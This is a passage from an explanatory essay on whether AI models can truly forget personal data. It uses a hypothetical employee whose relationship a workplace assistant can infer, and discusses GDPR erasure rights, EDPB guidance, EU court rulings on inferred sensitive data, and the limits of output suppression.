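Here $V$ measures how much influence the target still has, $Q$ measures how useful the system remains, and $D$ measures how much the deletion has changed other things. The operator chooses the three limits before testing. With five paths, three kinds of user and three dates, there are 45 measurements of $V$, and all must pass. If one is missing, the operator cannot claim success, even if the other 44 pass.

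Dana's request would probably fail on the path that starts with her messages. If she keeps them, a capable assistant can still infer the relationship, so $V$ stays high, but deleting them lowers $Q$ because the assistant can no longer tell her when she is on leave. Xu and colleagues allow a request to distinguish permitted from forbidden uses of information. Dana could let the assistant use the leave dates for planning but not to infer anything about her private life. This closely matches what she wants, but enforcing it would again mean suppressing certain answers while the evidence stays in place.

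### When the law protects an inference

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, even if nobody has written it down explicitly. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, applied this definition to AI models at the request of the Irish regulator. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* states that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and that people may be able to extract data that are accurate or "inaccurate (because statistically inferred)". A guess about Dana and Lee could therefore be personal data even if it were wrong.

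Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to erasure, for example when a company no longer needs their data or had no legal basis for using it. Velli (2024) notes that in the second case, regulators can also impose fines or temporary limits on the processing. The right has exceptions, and lawyers still dispute how it applies to trained models. Bogen and colleagues think that requiring a company to delete a whole model at one person's request would probably be an extreme reading of the law, since the model also learned from thousands of other people's data.

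This right fits Dana's wishes better than the technical definition of unlearning does. Her employer has good grounds to keep the leave dates and the list of panel members because it needs them. It has much less reason to keep a conclusion about her private life, although it might argue that it needs to know about a couple when one partner could decide on the other's promotion. Dana therefore has a stronger legal claim to have the conclusion erased than the evidence, but only the evidence is easy to locate.

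The EDPB considers a model trained on personal data anonymous if the chance of extracting personal data from it, or of obtaining them through queries, is insignificant for every person whose data was used in training. The assessment must consider all means that the company or someone else is reasonably likely to use. Dana's company would have to test for unknown secrets about every employee in the messages, which is as impractical as querying the model about every possible couple.

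The Board clearly considered inference, since its references include the study in which Staab and colleagues inferred Reddit users' personal attributes. But that study tested inference from the prompt, not from training data. The distinction matters for Dana because even if her employer's model were anonymous, feeding her messages into it would still be processing her data, so the GDPR would apply.

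On 1 August 2022, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, held in case C-184/20 that the name of a person's spouse or partner can indirectly reveal their sexual orientation, which has extra protection as sensitive data under Article 9 of the GDPR. The case concerned a Lithuanian ethics commission that published officials' declarations of interests online, which could include such names. Mason Hayes & Curran report that the Court considered whether someone could infer sexual orientation through "comparison or deduction". The advocate general, who advises the Court, had taken a different view.

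Van Bael & Bellis' *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data* concludes that people could oppose an online publication that lets others infer sensitive data, if the publication is not strictly necessary. A summary that named Lee as Dana's partner would very probably fall under the same rule, because a partner's name usually indicates the partner's sex.

It is harder to say whether the rule also covers the six threads. The Lithuanian declarations stated who the partner was, so readers had to make only one deduction. With Dana and Lee, readers must first infer the relationship. Wiggin summarise the ruling as covering data "likely, indirectly, to reveal" sensitive information. The six threads together are strong evidence of a relationship, though each is weak on its own. Protecting every message that makes a relationship slightly more likely would bring most office mail under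 Article 9. Applying the rule to the whole collection would be more sensible, especially when a company runs it through a system designed to find relationships.

The EDPB also lists voluntary measures meant to reduce the risks to people's rights when a company relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis for using data. The company can let people report memorised personal data and then assess unlearning techniques in response. It can also use output filters, or further training that attempts to "remove or suppress" personal data. The EDPB presents these measures as additional safeguards and does not say that a filter satisfies Article 17. Reporting may also be harder for Dana, who may have only a series of suggestive answers to show, than for someone who can show the prompt that produces their memorised telephone number.

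Enforcement has not settled the matter either. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, but Xu and colleagues report that a court later set the decision aside.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a new GDPR definition of personal data in its Digital Omnibus package. Whether information counted as personal would have depended on who held it. IAPP reported in February 2026 that a draft from the Council, which represents the member states, had dropped the new definition. A further draft of 21 May also left it out, along with two of the Commission's three other main GDPR reforms, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The proposal was still before the Council in June 2026. The new definition would have made little difference to Dana's employer, which knows who she is, but it might have helped a provider that stores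 chats without names.

### What should count as compliance

Some people would accept suppression if a company has tested it well. They can point to the 2014 case that made the right to be forgotten famous, which Mario Costeja González won against Google over search results about his past financial difficulties. Google had to remove the links from results for his name, but the newspaper pages could stay online, so the ruling only made the information harder to find. If Dana's main fear is that a colleague will ask the assistant about her, a block that survives persistent questioning would remove most of the danger.

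The comparison is limited because Google linked to other people's pages, while a company with its own model controls both the answers and the parameters behind them. Suppressed information also often comes back in recovery tests, and a filter offers no protection once someone has a copy of the model without it. The EDPB accordingly says that regulators should consider direct access to a model when they assess whether it is anonymous.

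Others object to the word "unlearning" because it suggests that the information is gone. Yoon and colleagues would reserve it for deleting a precisely specified set of training data. Bogen and colleagues use the word more loosely, but they doubt that any unlearning method will deliver full legal compliance. They want policymakers to define a reasonable best effort for companies that rely on such methods. They point out that a deletion request under the GDPR may have nothing to do with the model's outputs, so a company could suppress every unwanted answer without fulfilling the request.

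Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi (2025), in *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?*, approach the dispute through ethics. They distinguish three outcomes: the model never had the information or has forgotten it exactly, as with retraining without the data; it has forgotten the information imperfectly, as with most approximate unlearning; or it retains the information but does not act on it, as with an output filter. They argue that people may want, and sometimes deserve, the first outcome even when engineers consider it impractical. Which outcome a person is owed depends on the moral interest at stake, and developers rarely say which interest their method is meant to protect.

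For a memorised telephone number, a company can choose between these outcomes and compare their drawbacks. Dana's company can't offer exact forgetting unless it also keeps the evidence away from the assistant. Insisting on exact forgetting would therefore often leave people like her with nothing, or leave the company without records it needs. Suppression seems acceptable in such cases, provided that the company tests it with indirect questions and doesn't call it erasure.

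In an honest reply to Dana, the company would list the memories it deleted, the kinds of answers it now blocks, and the messages it kept and why. It would also tell her that it could not check the model's parameters. She would find this less reassuring than being told that the model had unlearned her secret, but she could use it to decide whether to leave the assistant connected to her mail.
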